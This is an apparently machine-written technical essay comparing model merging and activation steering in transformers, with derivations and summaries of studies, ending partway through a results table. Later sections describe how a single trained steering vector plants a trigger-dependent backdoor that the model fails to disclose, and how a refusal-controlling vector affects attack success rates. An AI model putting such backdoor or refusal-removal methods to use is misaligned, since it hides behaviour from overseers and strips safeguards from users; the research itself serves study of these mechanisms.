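# How weight changes and steering vectors differ, and where the analogy between model merging and combined steering fails

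## Weight deltas, steering vectors and the analogy between them

Model merging and activation steering both change the behaviour of a trained neural network by adding vectors. Merging changes the network's weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay the same from one input to the next. An engineer takes several copies of one model, each trained further on a different task, subtracts the original weights from those of each copy, and adds all the differences to the original weights to make a single model. Steering adds a vector to the hidden activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes anew for every input. This pushes the output towards a topic, tone or behaviour and leaves the weights unchanged.

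Model merging and combined steering both combine edits by addition, and in both, an edit that works well alone can lose some of its effect when another is present. This loss is usually called interference. Research on merging has produced several explanations for interference, and remedies for most of them, so it is a natural place to look when combined steering fails. Whether those explanations apply to steering depends on how similar the two operations are.

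### Inside a transformer

A language model of the transformer type splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model on which much of the early steering work took place, it has 1,600 entries and passes through 48 layers. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

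hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the stream as it enters layer l, and Fₗ is the layer's computation, which includes attention, which brings in information from earlier token positions, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Since layers only add to the stream, a vector added before layer 6 is still there at layer 40 unless a layer in between cancels it.

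Most of a transformer's weights sit in linear layers. A linear layer takes an input x and returns

y = Wx + b

where W is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed vector, the bias. The term Wx changes with the input; b is the same whatever comes in. Not every layer of every model has a bias, but the distinction matters a good deal for what follows.

### Weight deltas and task arithmetic

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. If θ₀ stands for all the original weights and θ₁ for the weights after fine-tuning on task 1, the weight delta is

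τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀

Researchers who work on model merging call a weight delta a "task vector". Others use the same name for a kind of activation vector, so "weight delta" is less ambiguous here.

A full weight delta has as many entries as the model has parameters. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, stores the change in far fewer numbers by freezing W and training two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change. The layer then computes (W + BA)x. For a square matrix 1,600 entries wide, a full delta holds 2.56 million numbers, while a LoRA adapter of rank 8 holds 25,600. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compare the main ways of adapting language models in *From Weights to Activations*. They report that LoRA matches or beats full fine-tuning on many tasks, but that combining several LoRA adapters cleanly remains difficult.

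The doctoral thesis *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) defines merging as combining separately trained networks directly in weight space, with no additional training data and little or no optimisation. It covers networks that learned the same task from different random starting points, which have to be aligned before averaging makes sense, and networks fine-tuned from the same model for different tasks. Only the second case is relevant to the comparison with steering. Because those networks share a starting point, the thousandth entries of two weight deltas refer to the same parameter, so adding the deltas is at least meaningful.

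Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues proposed the simplest rule for doing so in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, which they released in December 2022:

θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

The coefficient λ sets how far the merged model moves from the original. One can also subtract a delta. To make a model less toxic, for example, one can fine-tune a copy on toxic text and subtract the resulting delta from the original weights.

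It isn't obvious that this should work, since nobody trained the merged model to do anything. Crisostomi explains it by treating weight deltas as approximate gradients, and the simplest case shows the idea. Suppose that fine-tuning on task 1 consists of one step of gradient descent, with learning rate η, on that task's loss L₁. Then τ₁ = −η∇L₁(θ₀), and likewise τ₂ = −η∇L₂(θ₀). Their sum is

τ₁ + τ₂ = −η∇(L₁ + L₂)(θ₀)

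which is exactly the step that training on both tasks together would have taken. Real fine-tuning takes many steps. After the first one, each run computes its gradients at weights the other run never visits, so the equality becomes an approximation, and nothing guarantees that it stays a good one. The argument thus gives a reason for task arithmetic to succeed and also a reason for it to fail.

### Steering vectors

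Steering changes the stream while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

The vector v is the steering vector, and α is its coefficient. The site is the layer, the component of that layer, and the token positions where the vector is added. Once the addition stops, the model is the same as before.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. The method takes little compute because it finds v with only forward passes, whereas earlier work had searched for such vectors by gradient descent. They choose two short prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad them to the same number of tokens. They run the model on each prompt and record the stream just before a chosen layer. They then subtract one record from the other to get the steering vector, which is strictly one vector for each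 token position in the prompts. They multiply it by a coefficient, usually below 15, and add it to the stream at the same layer while the model reads the user's text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model continued with a declaration of love.

Steering can have large effects. Turner and colleagues found that with a vector for the topic of weddings, applied at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions mentioned weddings, against about 2% without steering. The effects can also be modest and make the text less fluent. On OPT, a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters, activation addition lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8. Both changes were smaller on LLaMA-3. A single vector may therefore already damage the text somewhat, so a fair measure of interference has to start from the benefit and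 damage each vector produces by itself.

One pair of prompts carries a lot of accident. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in spelling, in frequency and in the phrases they tend to appear in. The usual cure is to average over many pairs:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

Each xᵢ⁺ shows the property and each xᵢ⁻ lacks it. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so v points from the mean activation of one group to that of the other. *Steering Llama 2 with Contrastive Activation Additions* named this version contrastive activation addition and applied it to behaviours such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The two inputs in each of its pairs are the same multiple-choice question with different answer letters attached.

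Other groups also subtract activations but compare different kinds of inputs. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues compare inputs that contain an instruction, such as one about length or format, with the same inputs without it. The Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, describes an experiment on code in which the steering vector is meant to correct a model's prediction of a variable's type. The experimenters read activations only at the last token, compute a separate vector for each layer, and add it at that token too.

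Additive composition, the counterpart of merging, applies several of these vectors at once. At a single site it reads

h ← h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

Written as a formula, combined steering looks very much like task arithmetic. Both add a weighted sum of separately computed edits to a starting point, and a few coefficients set the weights. The edits and starting points themselves are less alike than the formulas.

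| | Weight delta | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Weights after fine-tuning minus weights before | Mean activations on one set of inputs minus mean activations on a contrasting set |
| Training | Always | None, when the vector is a difference of activations |
| Size in GPT-2-XL | Up to about 1.5 billion numbers | 1,600 numbers for each token position |
| Place | Every parameter that fine-tuning changed | The layer and token positions that the user picks |
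| Combination | θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τₙ) | h + α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ |

### How the two came to be compared

The comparison is about as old as activation addition. In a write-up of his group's work on steering a small maze-solving network, Alex Turner called task arithmetic a "dual" version of their technique and thought the two were complementary. The group also reported an early case of additive composition. One vector made the network ignore the cheese it was trained to find, another drew it towards the top-right corner, and the two did not seem to interfere when combined.

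When the group posted its GPT-2-XL results in 2023, readers asked how the method related to task arithmetic. One brought up task arithmetic's toxicity experiments, and one of the steering authors guessed that the method was "not particularly similar to our approach". Another reader couldn't tell whether the two were basically the same thing. Turner answered that his work was "very different", and in the same reply he repeated the passage that contains the word "dual". These statements are consistent if "dual" means a counterpart in another part of the network, but then the word is little reason to apply a result about merging to steering. Turner stressed the practical differences. Task arithmetic modifies weights and requires fine-tuning, while activation addition does neither.

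A critic in the same exchange took the opposite view, writing that an idea that works for modifying activations usually works for modifying weights, and vice versa. The critic also regarded averaging activations as more or less one step of gradient descent, which would make even the origins of the two vectors similar. This comparison has some support. If we score a direction v by how much further, on average, the xᵢ⁺ activations lie along it than the xᵢ⁻ activations do, the gradient of that score with respect to v is exactly the mean difference.

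But this gradient makes v better at telling two sets of activations apart, whereas a fine-tuning gradient makes the model's output better at a task. The argument above for adding weight deltas was that their sum approximates a step of joint training. That argument doesn't apply to a sum of mean differences. By the same algebra, it would apply to a sum of steering vectors that each came from one gradient step on the model's own loss, but most steering vectors aren't made that way. The critic's rule of thumb may still hold in practice. Nobody in the exchange had tested it, though the participants agreed that a direct comparison, for instance on reducing toxicity, would be a sensible experiment.

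Turner and colleagues later included both methods in a table that sorts interventions by where the vector acts and how it is obtained. Task arithmetic acts on weights and takes its vectors from differences after fine-tuning, while activation addition acts on activations and takes its vectors from differences between prompts. The table marks the remaining combinations as not applicable, though one could also obtain activation vectors by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and subtracting their activations. Because the two methods differ in both respects, if combined steering fails where merging succeeds, the cause could be either where the vectors are added or how they are obtained.

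By 2026, at least one survey-like work, by Ostermann and colleagues, discussed weight deltas and steering vectors under a single heading. They define composability as the ability to combine several adaptations without harmful interactions, and cite task arithmetic among the attempts to achieve it through "parameter or activation arithmetics". They also note that researchers rarely measure composability directly. They rate the evidence on composability in steering as mixed or thin, whether the vectors come from activation differences, optimisation or learned dictionaries of features. This evidence gives little basis for either assuming or ruling out that steering vectors add up as weight deltas do.

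One edit can also appear to cancel another when it has only left the other nothing to correct. In the discussion of *Steering Llama 2 with Contrastive Activation Additions*, a participant described steering a model after fine-tuning had removed nearly all of its sycophancy. The test detected no further change from steering.

### The diagnoses to test

Merging research offers four main explanations for why a sum of edits does worse than its parts:

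- **Sign conflict:** two weight deltas push the same parameter in opposite directions, so that adding them cancels some of what each had learned.
- **Redundant parameters:** many entries of a weight delta do little for its own task but still disturb the others in the sum, which is why the method TIES-Merging trims them before it adds.
- **Overlap in the inputs that edits respond to:** a weight delta changes the model's output on inputs that belong to another task, a failure of the property that researchers call weight disentanglement.
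- **Wrong scaling:** the combined change is too large or too small, even where every delta had a suitable size by itself.

Each of these diagnoses is about parameters, or about functions that depend on parameters. A steering vector also has entries with signs and sizes, so it is easy to apply a merging remedy to a set of steering vectors, but it is less clear whether the remedy then repairs the fault it was designed for. Each entry of a weight delta changes one particular connection in the network, while each entry of a steering vector is one coordinate of a stream that every later layer reads as a whole. A steering vector, as defined here, is also the same for every input, so it is hard to say which inputs belong to it. The questions are therefore whether each diagnosis has a counterpart when vectors are added to activations, and what can go wrong there that does not arise in merging.

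## A product with the input versus a fixed offset

The difference between a weight delta and a steering vector is easiest to see in a single linear layer. Let h be the layer's input. Fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, and the layer then returns

(W + ΔW)h + b = Wh + b + ΔWh

The delta changes the output by ΔWh, which depends on h. Steering at the layer's output gives

Wh + b + v

where v already includes its coefficient. Here the change is v for every h.

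In a layer with two inputs and two outputs, a weight delta with a 2 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere adds (2, 0) to the output when the input is (0, 1) and nothing when the input is (1, 0). Adding the steering vector (2, 0) to the output matches the delta on the first input but also adds (2, 0) on the second, and no other vector matches the delta on both. Adding a vector v to the layer's input h doesn't help, because W(h + v) + b = Wh + b + Wv, and Wv is the same for every input.

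*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) hypothesizes that adding the same vector at every token partly explains why steering vectors trained for reasoning fell short of a fully trained model. It proposes replacing h + s, where s is the learned vector, with h + BA·h_MLP, where BA is a rank-4 LoRA adapter and h_MLP is the intermediate vector inside the feed-forward network. Both versions add a vector to the residual stream, but the second computes a new one for each token.

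### Steering as a change of bias

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put both kinds of edit into one formula:

(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

The coefficients m₁ and m₂ set the strength of each part. Fine-tuning a layer can change both W and b, LoRA in its usual form changes only W, and steering changes only b, with Δb equal to the steering vector v. Xu and colleagues use the shared form to compare how the three kinds of edit behave as their coefficients grow.

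We can also write the bias as part of the weights by appending a constant 1 to the input h, giving (h, 1), and attaching b to W as an extra column. The product of [W b] and (h, 1) is still Wh + b. In this notation, a weight delta is [ΔW Δb] and a steering vector is [0 v]. A steering vector is therefore a weight delta that acts only on the constant coordinate.

Adding n steering vectors at one site gives [0 v₁ + … + vₙ], which again has a single nonzero column. This is therefore equivalent to steering with one vector, and the later layers receive only the total. By contrast, the sum of n LoRA adapters of rank r can have rank as high as nr. It can depend on many different features of the input, so one adapter can act on inputs where another has no effect.

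A bias acts at every token position, in both the prompt and the generated text, so a steering vector equals a bias change only if the user adds it at every position. Xu and colleagues do not state this condition for the bias identity. Neither the Bau Lab's last-token vector for code nor activation addition, with its separate vector for each prompt position, meets this condition.

Whether adding a steering vector v is equivalent to changing a bias also depends on the architecture. In many transformers, the last linear layer of a block, the down-projection of the feed-forward network, adds its output directly to the residual stream. Adding v to the stream after the block is then the same as adding v to that layer's bias. But *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) points out that some models, including Gemma 2, normalise the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts before adding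 them to the stream. In these models, a change to the bias goes through the normalisation first, so its effect on the stream varies from token to token.

If a layer has no bias, a weight delta can sometimes act as one. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) notes that the weights can recover the contribution of query and key biases if the input contains a constant direction. Suppose a vector a satisfies a·h = 1 for every input h. Then the rank-one delta vaᵀ adds v(a·h) = v to every output. If a·h varies slightly, so does the offset.

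### The constant share of a weight delta

The same question also runs the other way: how well could a fixed vector replace a given weight delta? Let μ be the mean of h over some set of inputs. Then

ΔWh = ΔWμ + ΔW(h − μ)

The first term is constant, and the second averages to zero. ΔWμ is the fixed vector closest to ΔWh in mean squared error, because the mean minimises mean squared distance. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to turn weight deltas into steering vectors by replacing an approximate shift that depends on the input with its mean over a dataset.

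Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, face the same choice when they try to store an instruction in a model. For each token they record δ, the difference between the attention output with the instruction in the prompt and the output without it. The best fixed vector is again the mean of these differences, which they offer as a justification for averaging contrasting activations in steering. They also fit a matrix M to the same differences by minimising

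Σᵢ ‖Maᵢ − Wδᵢ‖²

where aᵢ is the attention output without the instruction and W is the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network. A fixed vector leaves all the variation between tokens as error, while the matrix can follow whatever part of it is linear in a.

Mazzawi and colleagues applied the vectors and matrices together to Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. In one experiment, they stored an invented 32-entry dictionary in the model, which then answered correctly 91% of the time without the dictionary in its prompt. A fixed vector at a given layer adds the same offset whichever entry the user asks for. For this task, they folded the vector into the down-projection's weights instead of its bias, so it too was multiplied by an activation.

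The size of the constant part is easy to calculate for a rank-one delta, ΔW = uaᵀ. This delta measures how far the input lies along a and adds that multiple of u to the output:

ΔWh = u(a·h)

Let a·h have mean m and standard deviation s. The mean squared length of the change is ‖u‖²(m² + s²), and the constant part contributes ‖u‖²m². The constant share is therefore

m² / (m² + s²)

This formula follows directly from the definitions and is not taken from any of the works named here. The values below are illustrative. With m = 3 and s = 1, the share is 9/10, or 90%, so a fixed vector reproduces most of the change. With m = 0.5 and s = 1, the share is 0.25/1.25, or 20%, so the fixed vector misses most of it. How constant trained deltas are has to be measured.

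For a delta of higher rank, the same share is ‖ΔWμ‖² divided by the mean of ‖ΔWh‖².

The constant share also depends on which inputs are included in the mean. Suppose a·h has mean 3 on the delta's own task and mean 0 on other text, with standard deviation 1 on each. On the task, the constant share is 90%. On an equal mixture, the overall mean is 1.5 and the mean square is 5.5, so the share falls to 2.25/5.5, or about 41%. A steering vector fitted to the task would add 3u everywhere, including on the other text, where the delta adds nothing on average, and a test on the task alone would not show this problem.

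A large constant share also doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. It measures squared length at one site, and the later layers may be far more sensitive to the remaining 10%. For example, if the delta is meant to make the model answer yes to some questions and no to others, that behaviour may depend on the part that varies with the input.

### Through a feed-forward network

A steering vector is a fixed offset only at its site. Once it passes through a nonlinear part of the model, its effect depends on the input too. Many language models use a gated feed-forward network, which computes

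W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

where φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The factor φ(W_g h) acts as a set of gates on the entries of W_u h, and W_d is the down-projection.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares small changes to h with small changes to the three matrices W_g, W_u and W_d. Adding a vector v to h shifts the input of the gates by W_g v, while changing the weights by ΔW_g shifts it by ΔW_g h. The same holds for W_u. To a first approximation, both shifts then pass through the rest of the network in the same way. Fine-tuning can also change W_d, which adds ΔW_d times the gated vector to the output, and steering before the network cannot reproduce this term. Adila and colleagues conclude that one should steer after the network instead.

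Their conclusion does not transfer directly to fixed vectors, because what they call steering can depend on h. Their method multiplies the activation by a learned matrix, or passes it through a small learned network, and adds the result. On average, these edits came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% of the parameters. A fixed vector added after the network can supply only the mean of the missing term.

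The first-order formula also shows how a fixed vector can have different effects on different inputs. If φ is the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, a gate with a clearly negative input stays closed and blocks a small v. On another input, the same gate may be open and let v through. Two vectors can therefore interfere even though they add at the site, because the first may open or close gates that the second must pass through. Weight deltas can interfere in the same way, but they are trained with the gates in place, whereas a difference of mean activations is computed without accounting for the gates' effect on it.

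### Attention with a vector at every position

Attention mixes information between tokens, so it needs its own calculation. An attention head gives each position i a query qᵢ = W_Q hᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K hᵢ and a value W_V hᵢ. It scores each position j that it may read from by

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the query. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. The head's output is the weighted average of the values. Adding the same number to all of a query's scores changes nothing, since the factor it contributes cancels in the division.

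For now, leave out normalisation and any encoding of position inside the head. If the user adds v to the input at every position, the product of query and key becomes

qᵢ·kⱼ + qᵢ·(W_K v) + (W_Q v)·kⱼ + (W_Q v)·(W_K v)

*On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) gives the same four-term expansion for position vectors, which are added to the input and differ by position. When the same v is added at every position, the second and fourth terms are equal for all keys, so the softmax cancels them. Of the added terms, only (W_Q v)·kⱼ changes how the query divides its attention.

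The values change too, each by W_V v. Since the attention weights add up to one, this shifts the head's output by exactly W_V v. The vector therefore raises the attention scores of some keys relative to others and adds a fixed offset to the head's output.

In *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023), Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür proved the corresponding result for biases and checked it on trained models. Adding v at every position has the same effect as adding W_Q v, W_K v and W_V v to the query, key and value biases. Namazifar et al. replaced each kind of bias in RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with random numbers between −5 and 5. On a sentiment test, random key biases left the accuracy at 96.4%, random query biases lowered it to 70.1%, and random value biases lowered it to 49.1%.

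A delta to W_Q adds (ΔW_Q hᵢ)·kⱼ to the product of query and key, whereas steering adds (W_Q v)·kⱼ. Because hᵢ varies from one query to the next, a weight delta could make pronouns attend to names without changing how other words attend. Steering at every position favours the same keys for every query in the head. O'Desky proves that a score of this kind splits uniquely into a part that multiplies query content by key content, parts that depend on only one of the two, and a constant. Weight deltas to W_Q and W_K can change the multiplicative part, but steering at every position does not.

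In this simplified head, summed steering vectors have fewer ways to interact than merged weight deltas. If one model changed W_Q and another changed W_K, merging them adds to the scores the product (ΔW_Q hᵢ)·(ΔW_K hⱼ), which neither model had alone. Summing two steering vectors also produces cross terms, (W_Q v₁)·(W_K v₂) and (W_Q v₂)·(W_K v₁), but these are the same for every key, so they cancel in the softmax.

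The effects of steering vectors on attention still do not add up perfectly. Suppose a query attends equally to two keys, and each of two steering vectors raises the first key's score by 1 relative to the second's. One vector moves the first key's weight from 50% to 73%. Both together move it to 88%, less than the 96% that adding the two gains would give. The softmax is nonlinear, so the changes in attention weight do not add even though the score differences do. Conflicting signs do not cause this shortfall, since both vectors push the same way.

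Experiments disagree on how much the shift in attention matters, partly because they steer at different sites. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studies vectors added directly to the queries, which can act only by changing attention. On Llama 3.1 8B, this steering lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 75.2% to 22.5%. Removing the vector components that drew attention away from the most attended tokens brought accuracy back up to 66.6% and kept over 95% of the steering effect.

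A vector added to the residual stream also reaches the values and the feed-forward network, and its effect can then depend much less on the attention scores. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) examines a vector that controls whether a model refuses requests. Freezing the attention weights as they were without steering made little difference. Removing the vector's influence on the values, or its direct influence on the feed-forward networks, changed the average attack success rate by at least 45%. The vector's direct contribution to the values, which corresponds to W_V v in the simplified head, accounted for 73.4% of the loss from freezing the value path. Much of the effect on refusal therefore came from the fixed offset, but refusal may not be typical of tasks that require the model to look something up in its prompt.

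Torop and colleagues give another reason why the attention shift may be small at ordinary coefficients. In Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, they could make vectors added to the queries three to eight times as strong as vectors added to the input of attention before more than 3% of responses degraded or, on a test of truthfulness, before performance peaked. Vectors added to the values had about the same limit as vectors added to the input. A user who steers the input therefore has to stop at the limit for the values, well below the limit for the queries.

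### Attention with a vector at selected positions

The cancellation fails if the user adds v at only some positions. Only the attention scores for steered keys then include the term qᵢ·(W_K v), so each query attends more or less to the steered positions depending on how well it matches W_K v. If the query's position is steered too, the fourth term, (W_Q v)·(W_K v), also appears only in those scores.

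The offset to the output also stops being fixed and becomes W_V v times the share of attention that goes to steered positions. If 10% of a query's attention goes to those positions, the offset is 0.1 W_V v, and at 90% it is 0.9 W_V v. So even in this simplified head, the effect of a fixed vector at selected positions depends on content, although the user has no direct control over that dependence.

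Using two steering vectors brings back the cross terms. If v₁ is added at the query's position and v₂ at a few earlier positions, the attention scores for those earlier positions gain the term (W_Q v₁)·(W_K v₂), which is absent when either vector is used alone. A positive term increases the query's attention to the positions with v₂, and a negative one reduces it. Two vectors that pass every test separately can therefore interfere through attention. Comparing their directions in the residual stream may not reveal this, because W_Q and W_K transform the vectors before their dot product is taken.

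### Rotary position encoding

Many current language models tell a head where tokens are by rotating its queries and keys. Rotary position encoding splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) writes the resulting product as

qᵢᵀ Rⱼ₋ᵢ kⱼ

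where the rotation R depends only on the distance between the two tokens.

Adding v at every position is still the same as changing the three biases, because the rotation R comes after them. But the terms that cancelled before become qᵢᵀRⱼ₋ᵢ(W_K v) and (W_Q v)ᵀRⱼ₋ᵢ(W_K v), which vary with distance, so the softmax no longer removes them. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) derives such a leftover term for key biases. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves a related result, that a rotary head can attend unevenly even when the input is identical at every position.

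Namazifar and colleagues' proof that key biases are redundant therefore does not hold for rotary models in general. Torop and colleagues leave rotary encoding out of their algebra and say that including it needs only minor modifications. That is true for a vector added to the keys after the rotation, because its effect still cancels. But when a vector is added to the input of attention, its contribution to the keys goes through the rotation and makes attention scores higher at some token distances than at others.

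The strength of this preference depends on which coordinate pairs W_K v lies in. In a common setting, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian. Over 1,000 tokens the slowest pair turns by only about a tenth of a radian, so a W_K v that lies mostly in such slow pairs still almost cancels. If it lies in the fast pairs, it can change the scores of neighbouring tokens by quite different amounts. Two steering vectors also produce cross terms that depend on distance, even if the user adds both at every position.

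Steering still differs from a weight delta under rotary encoding. A delta to W_Q contributes (ΔW_Q hᵢ)ᵀRⱼ₋ᵢkⱼ, which multiplies the content of the query by the content of the key, whereas each term from v depends on the content of at most one of them and on the distance between their positions.

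## How closely trained weight deltas resemble fixed offsets

A weight delta's effect can vary with the input, but if a task calls for much the same change on every input, gradient descent may produce a delta that acts almost like a fixed vector. Some researchers have tested this by measuring what trained adapters add to the activations. Others have trained fixed vectors and weight deltas on the same tasks and compared the scores. The results vary widely between tasks, and between models on the same task.

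### Adapters that add a single direction

The closest resemblance appears in work on out-of-context reasoning, where a fine-tuned model applies what it learned to questions unlike its training data. For example, a model trained to pick the risky option in many invented scenarios may later describe itself as risk-seeking, although nothing in its training data labelled those options as risky.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for the cause in Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on four kinds of task:

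- Always choose the risky option, or always the safe one. The test asks the model about its own attitude to risk.
- Predict the outputs of a function that has only a random six-letter name, such as one that computes 3x + 2. The test asks for a description of the function.
- Give distances and directions from a city with a codename such as "City 12345". The test asks which city it is.
- Act riskily when the prompt contains a trigger and safely otherwise. The test asks whether the model has such a backdoor.

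Wang and colleagues used rank-64 LoRA adapters only on the feed-forward networks, either in every layer or on the down-projection of one layer. Every method tested poorly on the backdoor task. On the other tasks, the single adapter did at least as well as the full set. The full set almost never passed the out-of-context test on the functions and locations tasks, probably because it overfitted to the training examples.

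They then measured what the best single adapter adds to its layer's output, ΔWh, on the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage. They computed the cosine similarity for all 780 pairs of these 40 vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Almost all the cosines were close to 1 in absolute value, so the vectors lay along essentially one direction, although an adapter of rank 64 can add vectors in up to 64 independent directions.

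If that direction accounts for the adapter's whole effect, steering with it alone should reproduce that effect. Wang and colleagues extracted a steering vector from the vectors that the adapter adds. They either scaled each added vector to length 1 and averaged them, or took their first principal component, the single direction that best fits them. They set the steering vector's length to the average amount that the adapter adds along that direction. On the function 3x + 2, the extracted vectors produced out-of-context reasoning, in some early layers about as well as the adapter, but the results varied more and the models generalised less well.

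Vectors trained from scratch did better, equalling or beating the adapters on every task except the backdoor task. However, Wang and colleagues added these vectors only at certain tokens: the last token before the answer for the risk tasks, and the tokens of the codename for functions and locations. Restricting the vector to the codename supplies some of the input dependence that a weight delta would have to learn. For example, a vector that makes the model treat "City 12345" as London is never added at the word "Paris". They also added the vectors before the normalisation that follows Gemma 3's feed-forward networks, so, as in Gemma 2, the shift in the residual stream still varies from token to token.

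An obvious vector for the city task is the difference between the model's activations for "London" and for "City 12345". This difference also worked well in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity to such differences. Vectors trained with different random seeds also had low similarity to one another. Quite different offsets can therefore produce the same behaviour, so a low cosine similarity between two edits doesn't show that they do different things.

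Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents the relevant concept and uses it in later computations, so pushing the activations towards it is enough. The safe-choice vector provides some direct support, since the words it most promotes include "cautious", "lowering" and words with similar meanings in other languages. The vectors from the other tasks had no such readable meaning. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of steering vectors trained for reasoning, describes a similar view as widespread, that steering strengthens existing computations rather than introducing new ones.

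### What a cosine near 1 leaves open

The absolute value of a cosine discards the sign, and the cosine itself discards the lengths of the vectors. For a rank-one delta, which adds u(a·h), every added vector lies along u, so every absolute cosine is exactly 1 no matter how a·h behaves. Three very different adapters would look identical by this measure:

| Value of a·h | What the adapter does |
|---|---|
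| 3 on every token | Adds the fixed vector 3u |
| 3 on the task, 0.1 on other text | Acts as a gate that is nearly closed outside the task |
| 3 on half the tokens, −3 on the other half | Pushes in opposite directions, with an average of zero |

A steering vector can perfectly replace the adapter in the top row. In the bottom row, the constant share (the part of the mean squared change that a fixed vector can reproduce) is zero. Wang and colleagues allow for this possibility when they write that the adapter has learned to "(conditionally) add a vector along a single direction".

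The vector extracted in the experiment worked to some extent, so the signs probably agreed on most of the training example's 20 tokens, at least for the function tested. If the signs had been evenly mixed, the average amount added along u would have been close to zero, and the extracted vector would have had almost no length. The experiment doesn't show whether the adapter added as much on the Trafalgar passage as on the training example.

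The amount added also seems to vary. Wang and colleagues left out the earliest tokens of each text because the added vectors there sometimes became much longer. Their histogram of cosines also leaves out the backdoor task, where a gate would be most useful. So the evidence for a fixed direction is strong on the other three tasks, but the evidence for a fixed amount is much weaker. Plotting the signed length along u for related and unrelated text would show which row of the table a trained adapter belongs to.

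### A trigger-dependent behaviour from a fixed vector

Wang and colleagues trained a single vector on a backdoor task, in which the model must behave in opposite ways depending on whether a trigger is in the prompt. They added the vector at the last token of every prompt and reached an accuracy of about 1.0 on new examples of the same kind. Adding the same vector to every prompt was therefore enough to produce trigger-dependent behaviour. Neither this vector nor a LoRA adapter made the model report its backdoor reliably, so both failed the out-of-context part of the task.

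Wang and colleagues propose that attention makes the effect of v depend on the trigger. Adding v at the last token changes that token's query by W_Q v, which raises its attention scores for any earlier token whose key points in a similar direction. If the trigger's value in some attention head happens to push the model towards risk, training can find a v that makes the last token attend to the trigger. The head then adds this push only when the prompt contains the trigger, because otherwise there is no matching key and no such value to add.

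An invented example gives a feel for the size of the effect. Let the last token attend equally to ten tokens, one of which is the trigger, and let v raise the trigger's score by 4. The trigger's share of the attention goes from 10% to

e⁴ / (e⁴ + 9) ≈ 86%

When the prompt has no trigger, none of the ten scores rises and each share stays at 10%. The offset is the same with or without the trigger, but the head copies completely different information to the last token.

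To test the idea, Wang and colleagues ran the steered model but replaced the last token's queries with those from the original model. When they did this in every layer, the trigger stopped working, so it depends on the changed queries. The refusal vector discussed above, by contrast, kept most of its effect when the attention weights were frozen. Wang and colleagues' experiment does not show that the trigger's values push the model towards risk, and they call their evidence preliminary.

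This result also affects how to interpret behavioural tests. When an edited model changes its behaviour only under some condition, the cause may be a weight delta whose output depends on the condition, or a fixed offset that makes the existing attention heads respond to it. Researchers can tell these apart only by measuring the edit's output at the point in the model where it is applied.

### One vector per layer for mathematical reasoning

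Math problems are a harder test because the right next step varies by problem and by token. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* describes an experiment that used one learned vector at the end of each layer in place of fine-tuning. In separate runs, the experimenters used reinforcement learning to train the fixed vectors, rank-4 LoRA adapters and the full set of weights. The model wrote several solutions to each problem and received a reward for each one with the correct answer in a box.

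GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH is a set of harder competition problems. The table gives the percentage of correct solutions when training and test problems came from the same set.

| Test and model | Before training | Fixed vectors | LoRA | Full tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
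| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
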